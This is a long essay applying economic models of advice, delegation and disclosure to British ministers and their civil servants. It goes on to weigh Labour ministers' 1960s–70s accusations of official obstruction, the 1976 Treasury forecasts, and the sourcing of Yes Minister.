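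If the minister let the officials set the payment, it would always be 0.1 too high, and her loss would be 0.1², or 0.010. That is a third of what she loses by listening to them and then deciding for herself. Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decision-maker generally loses less by delegating, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

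In the standard case, a minister who lets officials with bias b decide loses b². If she instead decides on their advice, and they can distinguish n ranges, she loses 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. With two ranges this equals b² + 1/48, and with more ranges the second term alone exceeds b², so delegating is better whenever officials can distinguish at least two ranges. Once the bias reaches 1/4, officials can't tell her anything, and she should delegate only if b² is less than the 1/12 she would lose by guessing, which requires a bias below about 0.29.

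That threshold depends on how much she already knows. If she knew which half of the scale the figure lay in, the threshold would fall to about 0.14. A minister who knows a subject well should therefore delegate less of it.

A minister can improve on full delegation by setting a spending limit and letting officials choose any payment below it. *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) traces the idea to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. Melumad and Shibano later showed that no other set of permitted decisions would do better in the standard case, and Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to more general preferences.

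The best cap is 1 − b, here 0.9. When the true figure is below 0.8, officials choose freely, which adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.0080, to the minister's expected loss. Above 0.8, they want more than the cap allows and settle for 0.9, which she would choose herself if she knew only that the figure was between 0.8 and 1. Those cases add 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0087. The cap reduces the loss only slightly at this bias, but the reduction grows quickly as the bias increases.

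| Minister's expected loss when the bias is | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| She listens, then decides | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Officials decide | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Officials decide, up to the best cap | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

A cap works only if the minister keeps to the arrangement. When officials choose 0.5, she can work out that the true figure is 0.4 and will be tempted to cut the payment. If they expect this, their choice becomes cheap talk. *Relational Delegation*, by Alonso and Matouschek, studies a decision-maker who stays in place while advisers come and go, and so has a reputation to protect. In that setting, a cap is the best arrangement for almost any distribution of the facts when biases are small. In British government the minister often leaves before the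 department's next big decision, so she has less reason to build a reputation for not interfering.

Officials can also undermine a cap by coming back with proof that the true figure is 0.95 and asking for more. Arve and Honryo show that if the minister can't refuse to reopen the question, she ends up giving officials no useful discretion.

Dessein found that a decision-maker who keeps a right of veto is usually worse off than if she delegated fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. He also found cases in which she should hand the decision to an intermediary.

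Delegation loses its advantage when a submission asks for a yes or no, as many do. Suppose a minister would approve any project that scored above 0.5, while her officials would approve any above 0.4. If they recommend every project above 0.4, the average score of those they recommend is 0.7, so she approves them all, as the officials would have done if she had delegated the decision. Sørensen and colleagues show in *Accept or Reject* that, in such cases, listening and delegating lead to the same outcome when the decision-maker has no information of her own. Bias still leads her to approve some bad projects, and a more biased adviser gets more of them through.

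The minister may also be able to control what the officials find out. Ivanov, in *Informational control and organizational design*, reversed Dessein's result by letting the decision-maker limit the precision of the expert's information without seeing it herself. Suppose she commissions a study that tells officials only which of four equal bands the payment falls in. The middles of neighbouring bands are 0.25 apart, so an official who wants the payment to be 0.1 higher does better by reporting honestly than by claiming the next band up. Her loss is 0.0052, less than under the best cap. But she can't restrict what officials already know, and those who run the schemes and keep the files usually know much more than any study she commissions would tell them.

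Deimen and Szalay (2024) allow the disagreement between the two sides to grow as circumstances become more extreme. They find that making extreme cases more likely favours delegation over communication, but that simply spreading out the possibilities doesn't change which is better.

### Formal and real authority

In the models so far, the officials know everything and the minister nothing. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) let each side decide how hard to work at getting information. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Like Weber, they explain the gap between the two by who has the information.

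In their model, a principal and her subordinate face several projects that look the same to anyone who hasn't studied them. At least one would be disastrous, so an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick at random. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she chooses her favourite whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate learns this, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because it is probably better than doing nothing. He then has real authority over the choice, although she could have refused.

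The more often the minister investigates, the less reason the official has to work, because she will overrule him when they disagree. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 80 to her. If she never investigates, he always finds a project and she gets 80. Suppose instead that she successfully investigates half the questions herself, and he responds by doing only enough work to find a project half the time. She gets 100 on the half she investigates. On the other half she gets 80 when he has found a project and nothing when he hasn't, an average of 40. Her overall average falls to 70, and she has also spent her own time investigating.

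Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation gives its boss slightly too much work, so that subordinates can count on her not to interfere. They add that it would be better if she could promise to spend the extra time on leisure, but nobody would believe her. The argument depends on how closely the minister and the official agree. If the official's preferred option were worth only 20 to the minister, she would get 20 by never investigating and 55 by investigating half the time. A minister with 50 submissions a day can therefore safely approve most of them unread only if her officials want much the same things as she does.

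Urgency also increases a subordinate's real authority. When a decision soon loses its value, the principal investigates less and approves more. A subordinate whose project doesn't suit her might therefore delay his proposal, but she may realise this and look harder at late proposals. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modelling it. It would give a minister reason to suspect Greenway's late submissions, though if most papers are late because of slow clearance, she can infer very little from lateness.

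Officials may also withhold information that would help a minister investigate. An official whose aims are close to hers benefits when she is well informed, but one who disagrees with her does better if she remains uninformed and accepts his proposal. Letting the official who disagrees make the decision would make him more open with her, because she could no longer use what he told her to overrule him.

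The model also shows why real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole point out that officials don't propose what they expect their minister to reject, so counting how often she overrules them is a poor test of her control. A minister who never overrules anyone may have complete control of her department or none.

### Facts the minister can check

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which an adviser can say anything, with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. British officials are often in the second position. The Civil Service Code forbids both lying and withholding information, but an omission is much harder to prove than a false figure.

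Suppose the department has run a trial of payments to farmers, and the result is a score from 0 to 100 that the minister can check if she sees it. She knows that officials favour payments. If they say nothing, she might assume an average score of 50. But officials with a score above 50 would have shown it to her, so she should assume a lower score, perhaps 25 on average. Officials with a score of 40 now have a reason to show it, so she should lower her estimate again. This reasoning repeats until she assumes that officials who say nothing have a score of 0, and they gain nothing by hiding any result. A sceptical minister can thus get officials to disclose even the results they would rather hide.

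In Arve and Honryo's model, officials still reveal the facts even if the minister must then settle the decision jointly with them. With equal weight for each side and a bias of 0.1, the payment ends up 0.05 too high and the minister's loss is 0.0025, less than a third of her loss under the best cap.

The argument breaks down when the minister doesn't know whether there is a result to show. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the department never ran a trial. Officials with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for officials who have none. In equilibrium, they show any score above about 41 and hide anything lower, and a minister who hears nothing reasonably guesses 41. If she is 90% sure that they have a result, the cutoff falls to about 24, but scepticism alone can't bring it down to zero.

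A public register of government trials would therefore make it harder for officials to withhold findings, even if it listed no results. A minister could also make it harder by routinely asking what studies exist before she asks what they found. She also needs to know which result officials would prefer. If some want payments to succeed and others want them to fail, she can't tell which kind of result they are hiding when they stay silent.

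### Choosing which studies to do

An adviser who reports every result honestly can still influence a decision by choosing what to study. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much he can gain. Ozbek's *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) summarises their approach as one in which the adviser commits to a way of producing information, and the only constraint is that the beliefs the decision-maker might hold afterwards must average out to what she believed before.

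Suppose the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that payments will clean up the rivers, and will approve them only if the chance is at least 50%. She refuses if there is no trial, and approves 30% of the time if a trial shows perfectly whether payments work. Officials who want approval do best with a trial that always succeeds if payments work but also succeeds three times in seven if they don't, perhaps because the officials chose farms where conditions are favourable. This trial succeeds 60% of the time. Payments actually work in half of those cases, so a success raises the minister's belief to exactly 50% and she approves.

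The officials have doubled the chance of approval without hiding anything, and the minister knew how they had designed the trial. Approving is reasonable, since a 50% chance meets her standard, but on average she does no better than if she had refused without a trial.

This hardly counts as steering, because the officials know no more about the scheme than she does. It becomes steering if they also know that the chosen farms are unusual and don't tell her. She needs a say in the design here, which a full account of the results can't replace.

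In the cheap-talk model of Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, an adviser who chooses what to learn and pays for it reports everything he finds, because he has no reason to pay for information he would withhold. A minister's officials might therefore tell her everything they know, and she could still miss inconvenient facts because nobody looked for them.

However, slanted information may reflect a minister's wishes more than her officials' if she has already made up her mind. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) shows that the information reaching a sufficiently biased policymaker will take on the policymaker's bias. A one-sided briefing therefore doesn't prove that officials are pursuing their own policy.

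### Two advisers who disagree

Most governments can get advice from more than one source, and the value of a second adviser depends on which way that adviser leans. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who hears two fully informed experts in turn and can't check what either tells her. She gains nothing from adding the more biased expert if both lean the same way, but she always gains from hearing both if they lean in opposite directions. One round of advice doesn't reveal everything the experts know, but letting them rebut each other can.

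When facts can be checked, a minister with opposed advisers has much less need to be sceptical. If the environment department wants a ban and the agriculture department doesn't, any trial result will help one of them, and that department will show it to the minister even if she didn't know there had been a trial. This works only if both departments know the result and put their cases to her separately. She loses this protection if officials agree a joint line beforehand.

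In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study how to get advisers to look for evidence. They assume that an employer can base advisers' rewards on what she decides, but not on how well they searched. An adviser who is told to look at both sides may find one argument for change and another against it. The two cancel out and the decision stays the same, so he earns nothing by finding the second. It can be cheaper to pay one person to argue for change and another to argue against it, as lawyers do in court, because each then has a reason to keep looking. Each also has a reason to hide evidence that hurts his case, which is safe only if his opponent can find it. Some evidence on how often this works comes from governments that have given ministers rival advisers.

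### Unknown motives, repeated decisions and imperfect ministers

Nearly all of these results assume that the minister knows her adviser's bias. In government she often has to guess it, and she may guess wrong. Suppose the officials in the payments example want exactly what she wants, but she believes their bias is 0.1, so she pays 0.15 when they say "low" and 0.65 when they say "high". The officials choose whichever word leads to the better payment for her, but her loss is still 0.026, whereas it would have been zero if she had trusted them.

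Some ministers do suspect officials of bias. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) quotes Suella Braverman, who said as attorney-general in 2022 that the civil service had "a Remain bias", meaning one against leaving the European Union. She had seen officials resist ministers' measures, but officials who share a minister's aim may also resist a measure because they think it won't achieve that aim.

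In Lodato and colleagues' own model, politicians and officials each know their own motives but not each other's, and an election falls between two rounds of decisions. A well-meaning official may let a bad but popular policy through because he hopes it will get a good politician re-elected. Influential officials can also make politicians pander less to voters, since a politician gains less by holding office if officials may change her policy anyway. Neither effect can appear in a model of a single decision. Officials who expect to advise the same minister again also have a reputation to lose, though many will have changed jobs before a forecast proves wrong.

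The models also assume that the minister draws every inference correctly. Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000), written with financial advisers in mind, drops that assumption and makes the listener's sophistication uncertain. In laboratory cheap-talk games, players tend to tell the truth, and to believe others, more than the theory predicts.

When officials' bias is small, a minister can lose less by believing them than by reasoning perfectly and trusting nobody. If she believed every figure they gave her, they would steer every decision and she would pay about 0.1 too much each time, but her loss would be 0.010, against 0.031 for the sceptical minister. The credulous minister does worse than the sceptical one when the facts can be checked. If she takes silence about a trial to mean an average result, she will assume a score of 50, so officials can hide every result below that, and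 the hidden results will average 25.

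## Ministers' diaries and memoirs: the Labour governments of the 1960s and 1970s

The models can explain why a minister might suspect her officials, but they can't show whether real ministers did or whether they were right. In Britain, the best-known accusations come from ministers and aides in the Labour governments of Harold Wilson (1964–70 and 1974–76) and James Callaghan (1976–79), several of whom published diaries or memoirs accusing officials of steering or obstructing them. Other ministers in the same cabinets disagreed, a few officials replied, and historians can now check some of the stories against government files.

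### Crossman and Sharp at Housing

Richard Crossman became housing minister in October 1964 and, by his own account, knew virtually nothing about the department. Five days later he compared his office to "a padded cell" in a diary entry reproduced in The Diary Junction's *My room is like a padded cell* (2017). He felt like a patient whose nurses occasionally let an ordinary person visit him. The nurses were his civil servants, led by Dame Evelyn Sharp, the permanent secretary since 1955. In 1967 Crossman told an official inquiry that senior civil servants were an organised "conspiracy" against ministers, according to the inquiry's papers (Theakston, 2004, *The 1964-70 Labour Governments and Whitehall Reform*).

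Crossman's diary and the accounts of people around him describe several decisions in enough detail to test that charge. One concerned rent controls, which the Conservatives had loosened and Labour had promised to restore. Crossman found that some clauses in his first, interim bill would not do what he wanted, so he asked Arnold Goodman, a lawyer from outside the department, to redraft them. Sharp was annoyed at first but came to accept that he might have a point, according to *The Academic in Office* (Watkins, 1965), a magazine profile that called Crossman the "undisputed master" of his department. For the main bill, which became law in 1965, Crossman set up two discussion groups that included outsiders, though both worked from a paper that officials had written. The accounts don't show whether the faulty clauses were an attempt to weaken the policy or just bad drafting.

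Crossman also wanted more houses. The University of Warwick's *Minister of Housing (1964-1966)* describes how he set a target of 150,000 public homes for 1965, but Callaghan, then chancellor, refused to pay for the full programme. The building societies then withdrew their promise to support private building. Crossman's own officials had little to do with either obstacle.

Officials may have influenced Crossman most on urban renewal, which he didn't describe as a struggle. The Spectator (1976) noted from his diary that he had settled on "comprehensive urban renewal" after less than a month in office. This largely meant demolishing existing houses, many of them sound, and building new ones. He was so new to the subject that he probably got much of this from his department. The historian Tristram Hunt, quoted in Stanley's *Evelyn Sharp*, later accused Sharp of outmanoeuvring Crossman and sanctioning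 the destruction of historic streets. But Wilson also wanted more homes built. When Crossman told him that he hoped to build 135,000 public homes a year, Wilson raised the figure to 150,000. Crossman could also resist demolition when he wanted to. James's 1977 review, *Dick's Diaries*, credits him with saving an area of Georgian houses in Islington.

Another of Crossman's examples concerns the education ministry, which he had expected to run. Officials there favoured a "binary" system that kept universities separate from technical and teacher-training colleges. Crossman had wanted to merge the two. In 1964 the new education secretary, Michael Stewart, "quietly accepted the departmental line", Crossman wrote, because Labour had no policy that committed him to change it. Stewart's successor, Anthony Crosland, also kept the system, and Crossman heard later that Crosland had never been convinced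 it was right. If so, officials got their way because their policy would continue by default and neither minister had a firm enough alternative to replace it. But Crossman's information was second-hand, and he partly blamed himself for not lobbying Crosland at the start.

Crossman sometimes resented ordinary advice. In August 1966 he wanted to ask building societies to hold their mortgage rates until a review had reported. His permanent secretary told him that he was conceding too much to another minister, George Brown, and should stand firm. Crossman found this "terribly negative" and went ahead anyway, so the official's open disagreement did not steer him.

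By 1970 Crossman had largely withdrawn the accusation. Theakston reports that Crossman no longer blamed the civil service for Labour's failures, and thought the main problem was that the government had no clear strategy and had prepared its policies badly before taking office. Bogdanor similarly argues that later ministers who complain of blocked policies sometimes had no clear priorities.

### Castle and the committees of officials

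Barbara Castle, who ran three departments between 1964 and 1970, made a broader complaint in "Mandarin Power", a 1973 Sunday Times article. She described a minister's life as "the loneliness of the short-distance runner", meaning that a minister is alone among officials and will soon move on. Yet when she published her diaries of those years in 1984, she wrote that she had taken to working with permanent secretaries "quite naturally" and "had no doubt I was boss". The two statements are compatible because a minister can give orders confidently and still have nobody to help her check what officials tell her.

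Thomas Balogh, Wilson's economic adviser, explained how officials could exploit that isolation. He told Wilson that ministers' responsibility for policy was largely a "fiction", because officials controlled what ministers were told and reached agreements between departments before any politician was involved. He also complained that officials, especially in the Treasury, were keeping crucial papers from him. The Labour Party told the 1967 inquiry that departments kept some ministers in the dark and used them as "tools", a claim that Wilson publicly scorned. Balogh and the civil service loathed each other, so officials may have withheld papers out of dislike rather than to influence a decision, but this still left Wilson with one fewer person who could tell him what was missing.

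Castle returned to government in 1974 as social services secretary. In October 1975 the Daily Mail reported that her senior officials were in revolt and resented the time they spent carrying out political decisions. Her permanent secretary, Sir Philip Rogers, said there was "not a word of truth" in the report, and Castle quoted his statement to the Commons (Hansard, 1975). His denial is weak evidence that the report was false, because a permanent secretary could hardly have confirmed such a story while still working for her.

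### Benn and Part at Industry

Tony Benn had the most serious conflict with his officials. He became industry secretary in March 1974, with Sir Antony Part as his permanent secretary. The Morning Star recounts that Labour had promised in the election to set up planning agreements between the government and large firms, and a National Enterprise Board that would put public money into industry and acquire important companies.

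Richards and Smith's *The lessons of Tony Benn as a Cabinet minister* draws on their interviews with Benn, his colleagues and his officials between 1996 and 1998. Benn recalled that Part said to him early on, "I take it you are not going to implement the manifesto." Benn responded by sending it to all the department's officials. He also remembered a paper Part had drafted that did not reflect Benn's views. Benn had his special advisers, Frances Morrell and Francis Cripps, rewrite it, and Part then went round the other permanent secretaries to try to stop the new version. If Part had succeeded, he would have steered the rest of the cabinet rather than Benn, who already knew what the paper said.

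Benn, who left the Department of Industry after 15 months, argued that officials want their department's work to continue as before and treat ministers like hotel guests who take "the bridal suite" for a year or two and then move out. On this account, officials can wear a minister down without winning the argument, because they can keep adapting the minister's policy to the department's view until the minister leaves.

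One official came close to confirming part of Benn's story. Benn didn't trust his briefs, so he showed them to trade unionists and his special advisers for a second opinion. The official told Richards and Smith that this "didn't do him any good, because we immediately started writing different kinds of briefs". It is unclear from the remark whether officials took out only commercial secrets and blunt comments about unions, or also facts that would have changed Benn's mind.

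Other officials rejected the charge. One said that Benn was "not thwarted exactly" but had received a good deal of unwelcome advice about "the realities of the situation". Another, who had worked with the Conservative ministers Norman Tebbit, Nicholas Ridley and Keith Joseph, said that officials would do their utmost for a radical minister who trusted them. The comparison is less convincing because those three served under a prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who wanted radical change, and Benn did not.

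In May 1974, two months into the job, Benn recorded in his diary that relations with Wilson had hit rock bottom. Officials complained that he would agree to a policy in a cabinet committee and then argue against it in full cabinet. Part thought that Benn worked "very much against his colleagues and against Harold Wilson". Former cabinet colleagues told Richards and Smith that he was isolated and had no influence over them. In June 1975 Wilson moved him to the energy department. Healey, as chancellor, and Sir Douglas Wass, the Treasury's permanent secretary, then developed an approach in which government, employers and unions would work together on each sector of industry. A white paper set out this approach in November 1975, according to IPPR's *Not all 'the bad old days'*.

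Wilson's opposition therefore explains the defeat of Benn's programme better than Part's resistance does. A minister with the prime minister's support could have overruled Part, and without it Benn would probably have lost in cabinet even if his officials had helped him. But the officials still bear some responsibility, because they justified their behaviour by loyalty to the government as a whole and decided for themselves when that loyalty outweighed their duty to Benn. Richards and Smith blame both sides, arguing that the officials were prepared to defy their minister and that Benn was naive to make enemies of officials and colleagues at the same time.

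Officials' conduct can also be read more sympathetically. A former senior civil servant, writing in the London Review of Books' *Ministers and Officials*, pointed out that parties write their manifestos without the civil service. Officials may therefore be examining a promise in detail for the first time when a new minister arrives to carry it out. Their objections will look like resistance, and some may be, but others will be practical problems nobody had raised before.

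Outsiders had little chance of telling the difference. In February 1975 Benn told the Commons that he had tried to make his department's discussion of alternative policies completely open. Michael Heseltine, for the Conservatives, then asked him to publish Part's advice about Kirkby, where Benn was supporting a workers' co-operative. Benn replied that this was a different question, about the relationship between ministers and civil servants (Hansard, 1975).

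### Incomes policy in 1975 and Sedgemore's dissent

In the summer of 1975 the pound was falling and ministers had to decide how to hold down wages. Joe Haines, Wilson's press secretary, claimed in *The Politics of Power* (1977) that Treasury officials used the crisis to try to rush the government into a legally enforced pay limit, which Labour had promised not to impose. Wilson's political staff argued against it, and he chose a voluntary limit of £6 a week. On Haines's account, the attempt to rush ministers failed because the prime minister had other advisers who saw the proposal in time. However, Healey, the Chancellor, also wanted legal powers in reserve, so Haines may have attributed to officials a policy that their own minister supported.

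Brian Sedgemore, a Labour MP who served as Benn's parliamentary aide, made similar complaints about the civil service as a whole. In a dissenting chapter written when the Commons Expenditure Committee reported on the civil service in 1977, he accused officials of delaying decisions, settling questions in their own committees before ministers discussed them, slanting statistics and giving ministers too little time to decide. The committee did not adopt the chapter. Wilson had told the committee that "if a minister cannot control his civil servants, he ought to go".

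Sedgemore's list covers most of the ways officials could steer a minister, but it doesn't show how often they used them. When he later tried to question Healey in the committee about a confidential paper by Treasury officials, it was the prime minister, Callaghan, who had him dismissed as Benn's aide. David Marquand, in *The Secret Constitution* in the London Review of Books, thought the dismissal intolerant, but called the book Sedgemore wrote afterwards silly, dangerous and an act of revenge.

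### Who buried the Fulton reforms?

Crossman made his 1967 complaint to the Fulton Committee, which Wilson had set up the year before to examine the civil service. One of its most influential members, the academic Norman Hunt (later Lord Crowther-Hunt), led a group that interviewed 600 people. It found 1,400 classes of civil servant with little movement between them, as a member of the group recalled in the New Statesman. The committee reported in June 1968 with 158 recommendations. It wanted to replace the classes with a single grading structure, take the management of the service away from the Treasury, open a civil service college and prefer recruits whose degrees were relevant to the work.

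The government created the new department and the college but only partly carried out much of the rest. In *The Civil Servants* (1980), Crowther-Hunt and the journalist Peter Kellner blamed senior officials for stifling the reforms. They also alleged that officials had restricted the committee from the start by excluding the organisation of departments and the relationship between ministers and civil servants from its remit.

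Theakston compared this account with the released files and found that Wilson himself opposed letting outsiders review how departments were organised, and had told Parliament that he did not intend to change the relationship between ministers and officials. Wilson also vetoed the preference for relevant degrees. When the cabinet first discussed the report, only Benn and Peter Shore supported Wilson's plan to accept its main proposals at once. Healey and Roy Jenkins, then chancellor, led the opposition, and Jenkins was furious that Wilson had not consulted him about taking the civil service away from the Treasury. Officials had lobbied ministers against the report, but Sir William Armstrong, the head of the Treasury, warned Wilson that shelving the report would make the government look ridiculous.

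The accusation has more substance for what happened next. Ministers lost interest and left officials to carry out a report on their own service. Armstrong, by then head of the civil service, thought a single grading structure unworkable, and his new department planned a much more limited merger. Crowther-Hunt and Michael Halls, Wilson's principal private secretary, complained to Downing Street in 1969 and 1970 that officials were weakening the reforms. Theakston found no sign that Wilson paid much attention. Officials did weaken the reforms, but this was closer to foot-dragging than to steering, because it came after the decision and people were telling the prime minister about it.

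Officials may have steered ministers on whether to move work out of departments into separate agencies. In 1969 Wilson asked for "major and more spectacular" examples of work that could be moved. Officials examined several and stressed the problems with them. Armstrong warned in 1970 that ministers might give up control and still be blamed. It is hard to tell whether he exaggerated, because the record of what he privately believed is mixed. In his own evidence to Fulton, he had proposed moving much of the government's work into such agencies.

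### The Treasury's forecasts in 1976

The 1976 case differs from the others because it involves forecasts that anyone can compare with what happened. The pound fell from $2 in March to $1.65 by late September, and Healey asked the International Monetary Fund for a loan. Pickford (2016), in *Britain's big bailout, December 15, 1976*, recalls that Britain had to promise significant spending cuts to get the $3.9 billion loan. The size of the cuts depended on how much the government would otherwise have to borrow, which Treasury forecasters estimated.

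On 15 December 1976 Healey told the Commons that, without new measures, the government would borrow £10.5 billion in 1977–78 and £11.5 billion the year after. He planned to cut this to about £8.7 billion and £8.6 billion (Hansard, 1976). According to *The Black Hole of Miscalculation*, a critical account from the left in the Scottish Left Review, the Treasury had given the IMF the same two forecasts, and the IMF based its demands on them.

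Borrowing was far lower than forecast. Economics Help's *UK* gives a forecast of £10.5 billion for 1976–77 and an outcome of £8.5 billion, and says that Healey was furious. The £10.5 billion may be the forecast for 1977–78, since it matches the one Healey gave the Commons for that year. But the 1977–78 figures also support his complaint. Borrowing that year was less than £6 billion, when the Treasury had expected £8.7 billion even after the cuts. If the cuts saved roughly what Healey said they would, the forecast he relied on was nearly £3 billion too high.

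Some writers suspect officials did this on purpose. The Treasury wanted lower borrowing, and a frightening forecast would have helped get it. Lobster, a magazine sympathetic to this view, says the Treasury had already published grossly inflated public spending figures in February 1976. It cites the memoirs of Sir Leo Pliatzky, a Treasury official at the time.

But an honest error of this size is easy to make, because borrowing is the difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the government expects to spend £60 billion and raise £49.5 billion, so it must borrow £10.5 billion. If it spends £1 billion less and raises £1 billion more, each forecast is wrong by about 2%, but borrowing is £2 billion, or nearly a fifth, lower than forecast. The Treasury had also just introduced cash limits on much of public spending, and departments that feared going over them spent less than expected.

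The forecasters had recently made the opposite mistake. In his April 1976 budget, Healey reported that borrowing in the year just ended had reached about £10.75 billion, more than he had forecast a year earlier. He blamed this mainly on an underestimate of how much inflation would add to public spending (Hansard, 1976). The low forecast is evidence that officials did not habitually exaggerate borrowing to get cuts, though they could still have done so on the one occasion when it mattered most.

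Healey did not treat the forecasts as precise at the time. When an MP questioned him in November about "the latest Treasury errors in financial forecasting", he replied that it was too early to say how the worsening economy would affect the next year's borrowing (Hansard, 1976). In December he told the Commons that the forecasts rested on unrealistically favourable assumptions, so he expected the truth to be worse. Officials trying to frighten him would have had little reason to choose favourable assumptions, unless they expected him to notice and add a safety margin.

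Officials would have been steering Healey only if they had believed in a lower figure and kept it from him. No such figure appears in any of the accounts, and Healey himself seems to have complained of incompetence. In his memoirs he joked that an economist is someone who gives an estimate when asked for a telephone number.

It is also unclear how much an accurate forecast would have changed. OFCE's *Politics and public deficits* (2025) points out that Britain's current account was almost in balance when it asked for the loan, so the government's immediate need was to restore confidence in the pound rather than close a large trade gap. A lower borrowing forecast might have calmed the markets and would have weakened the IMF's case for large cuts. But Healey asked for the loan after a run on the pound, and he couldn't have waited a year for better figures. The forecasts probably misled him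 about how much to cut, and the officials who made them were probably misled too.

### Ministers who reported no obstruction

Healey dismissed claims of "bureaucratic sabotage or political prejudice". According to Theakston, he thought the civil service's real weaknesses were an obsession with procedure and a tendency to produce "a soggy compromise". Jenkins mocked the idea that ministers are constantly fighting departmental opposition. Crosland denied that there was a continuous battle and said the problem was how to use what officials knew. Callaghan arrived at the Treasury in 1964 suspicious of his officials but soon got on well with them.

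These ministers served in the same governments as the accusers, so it is hard to believe that officials routinely obstructed every Labour minister. Their testimony is weaker evidence against steering, because a minister whom officials had steered successfully would also report no obstruction. Crosland, for example, saw no resistance from his officials, but if Crossman heard correctly, he kept their higher education policy without being convinced by it.

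Temperament and experience also affected what ministers noticed. Wilson had been a wartime official and admired the civil service so much that Marcia Williams, his political secretary, thought him blind to its faults. She blamed the government's disappointing record largely on its defeats by officials. They worked together in Downing Street for years, but neither seems to have persuaded the other.

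### What a diary can show

Crossman dictated his diary every week because he thought memory "a terrible improver" that made politicians' autobiographies unreliable. Prompt dictation prevents hindsight, but Crossman said in his introduction that his picture was still "neither objective nor fair". In *Crossman's brave attempt*, a review of his second volume, Sharp (1976) thought an instant diary probably less reliable about people and events than a considered account, and found that Crossman often contradicted himself. She said his main theme was self-defence, "the reason why so many public people write diaries". Sharp had her own reputation to defend, but James, who did not, noticed that Crossman nearly always turned out to be right in his own telling.

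A diary can also preserve a passing mood as if it were a settled judgement. In his London Review of Books article *The Castle Diaries*, the former Labour minister Edmund Dell wondered whether it was right to publish angry remarks that the speaker might have regretted at once.

Officials had far fewer chances than ministers to give their side. In June 1975 the government went to court to stop the publication of Crossman's first volume, largely at the urging of the cabinet secretary, John Hunt, according to the University of Warwick's *The Crossman Affair*. The government lost, and the diaries later became one of the sources for the television comedy *Yes Minister*. During the dispute, a peer asked whether former civil servants would also be free to publish their versions (Hansard, *Crossman diaries publication*). The Spectator (1984) noted that officials could say little while in post and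 that the Official Secrets Act bound them for life.

A diary is biased, but it is good evidence of what a minister had seen and believed on a particular date. A historian who later finds the department's file can compare the two and discover what officials knew that the minister didn't. The diary alone can't show this, because a minister can't record a fact that nobody told him. He can also only guess why officials left something out.

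Ministers could record only the steering they noticed, so their diaries contain more failed attempts than successful ones. Crossman's contemporaries heard about the faulty clauses in the rent bill because he caught them. If he had missed them, his diary might have recorded a good day's work on the bill. Benn could write down that he had received a brief and shown it to his advisers, but an official admitted only in an interview some twenty years later that the department had started writing its briefs differently.

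## Yes Minister and what insiders said about its accuracy

The material in Crossman's diaries reached its largest audience through the BBC2 comedy *Yes Minister* and its sequel, *Yes, Prime Minister*, which ran for 38 episodes between 1980 and 1988. The central character, Jim Hacker, is a well-meaning but vain politician who runs the fictional Department of Administrative Affairs and later becomes prime minister. His permanent secretary, Sir Humphrey Appleby, wants to protect the civil service and keep everything else as it is, and often gets his way by controlling what Hacker knows. Bernard Woolley, Hacker's private secretary, has to serve both men. People often cite the series as evidence of how officials behave because insiders supplied much of the material and others later vouched for its accuracy.

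### How the writers got their material

The idea for *Yes Minister* came from Antony Jay, a former editor of the BBC current affairs programme *Tonight*. Jay (1980), in *Informed Sources*, traced it to Sir Frank Soskice, a Labour politician who in 1961 begged the home secretary to reopen the case of Timothy Evans, who had been hanged for murder. In April 1965 Soskice, by then home secretary himself, refused to reopen it. Jay concluded that ministries have settled policies, and that the officials who brief a minister can persuade him to adopt them. Soskice's reversal fits that explanation, but he may also have learned something new in office.

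Jay also kept a cutting of Barbara Castle's 1973 article, which began as a talk to senior officials. In it she described a permanent secretary, Andy Cohen, who came to her office about seven times a day to tell her how unhappy her decision made him. Because Cohen told her what he thought, he was wearing her down rather than steering her.

Crossman's diaries gave Jay and his co-writer, Jonathan Lynn, far more. Jay listed the devices he found in them. Officials fixed meetings at awkward times, suppressed embarrassing reports and froze out advisers from outside the department. They falsely claimed that some organisation would object to a proposal, and they altered agreements when they wrote the minutes. The publication of the diaries also made other people willing to talk in confidence.

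Two of those people were Marcia Williams, Wilson's political secretary, and Bernard Donoughue, who ran the policy unit in Downing Street from 1974 to 1979. Jay told The Irish Times in *Politicians are concerned with fame, re-election and keeping their expenses* that neither knew about the other. After the first series, a senior permanent secretary invited the writers to see him and described how the cabinet secretary could tell off permanent secretaries, and the writers based a whole episode on this.

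Most serving officials were more guarded. In an interview for net.wars' *The need to know* (2015), Jay recalled that they would tell him nothing they thought he didn't already know, but would open up if he made a good guess. So he collected stories from politicians, who "told you the lot", and used them to get officials talking. Officials could then correct a story, but politicians had usually chosen the subject. Jay admitted that his published sources were almost all politicians, and said a permanent secretary's diary was badly needed to set beside Crossman's.

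Jay had political views on the subject too. While he and Lynn were writing the first script, his company was producing a television series by the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who told him that the central issue of the next decade was whether free nations could regain control of their administrative machines. Jay later wrote the foreword to Tullock, Seldon and Brady's *Government* (2000), an introduction to public choice theory, which treats politicians and officials as self-interested. DBx's *Quotation of the day* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Jay wrote that ten years' research had shown him that the public good is a constraint on government, not its objective.

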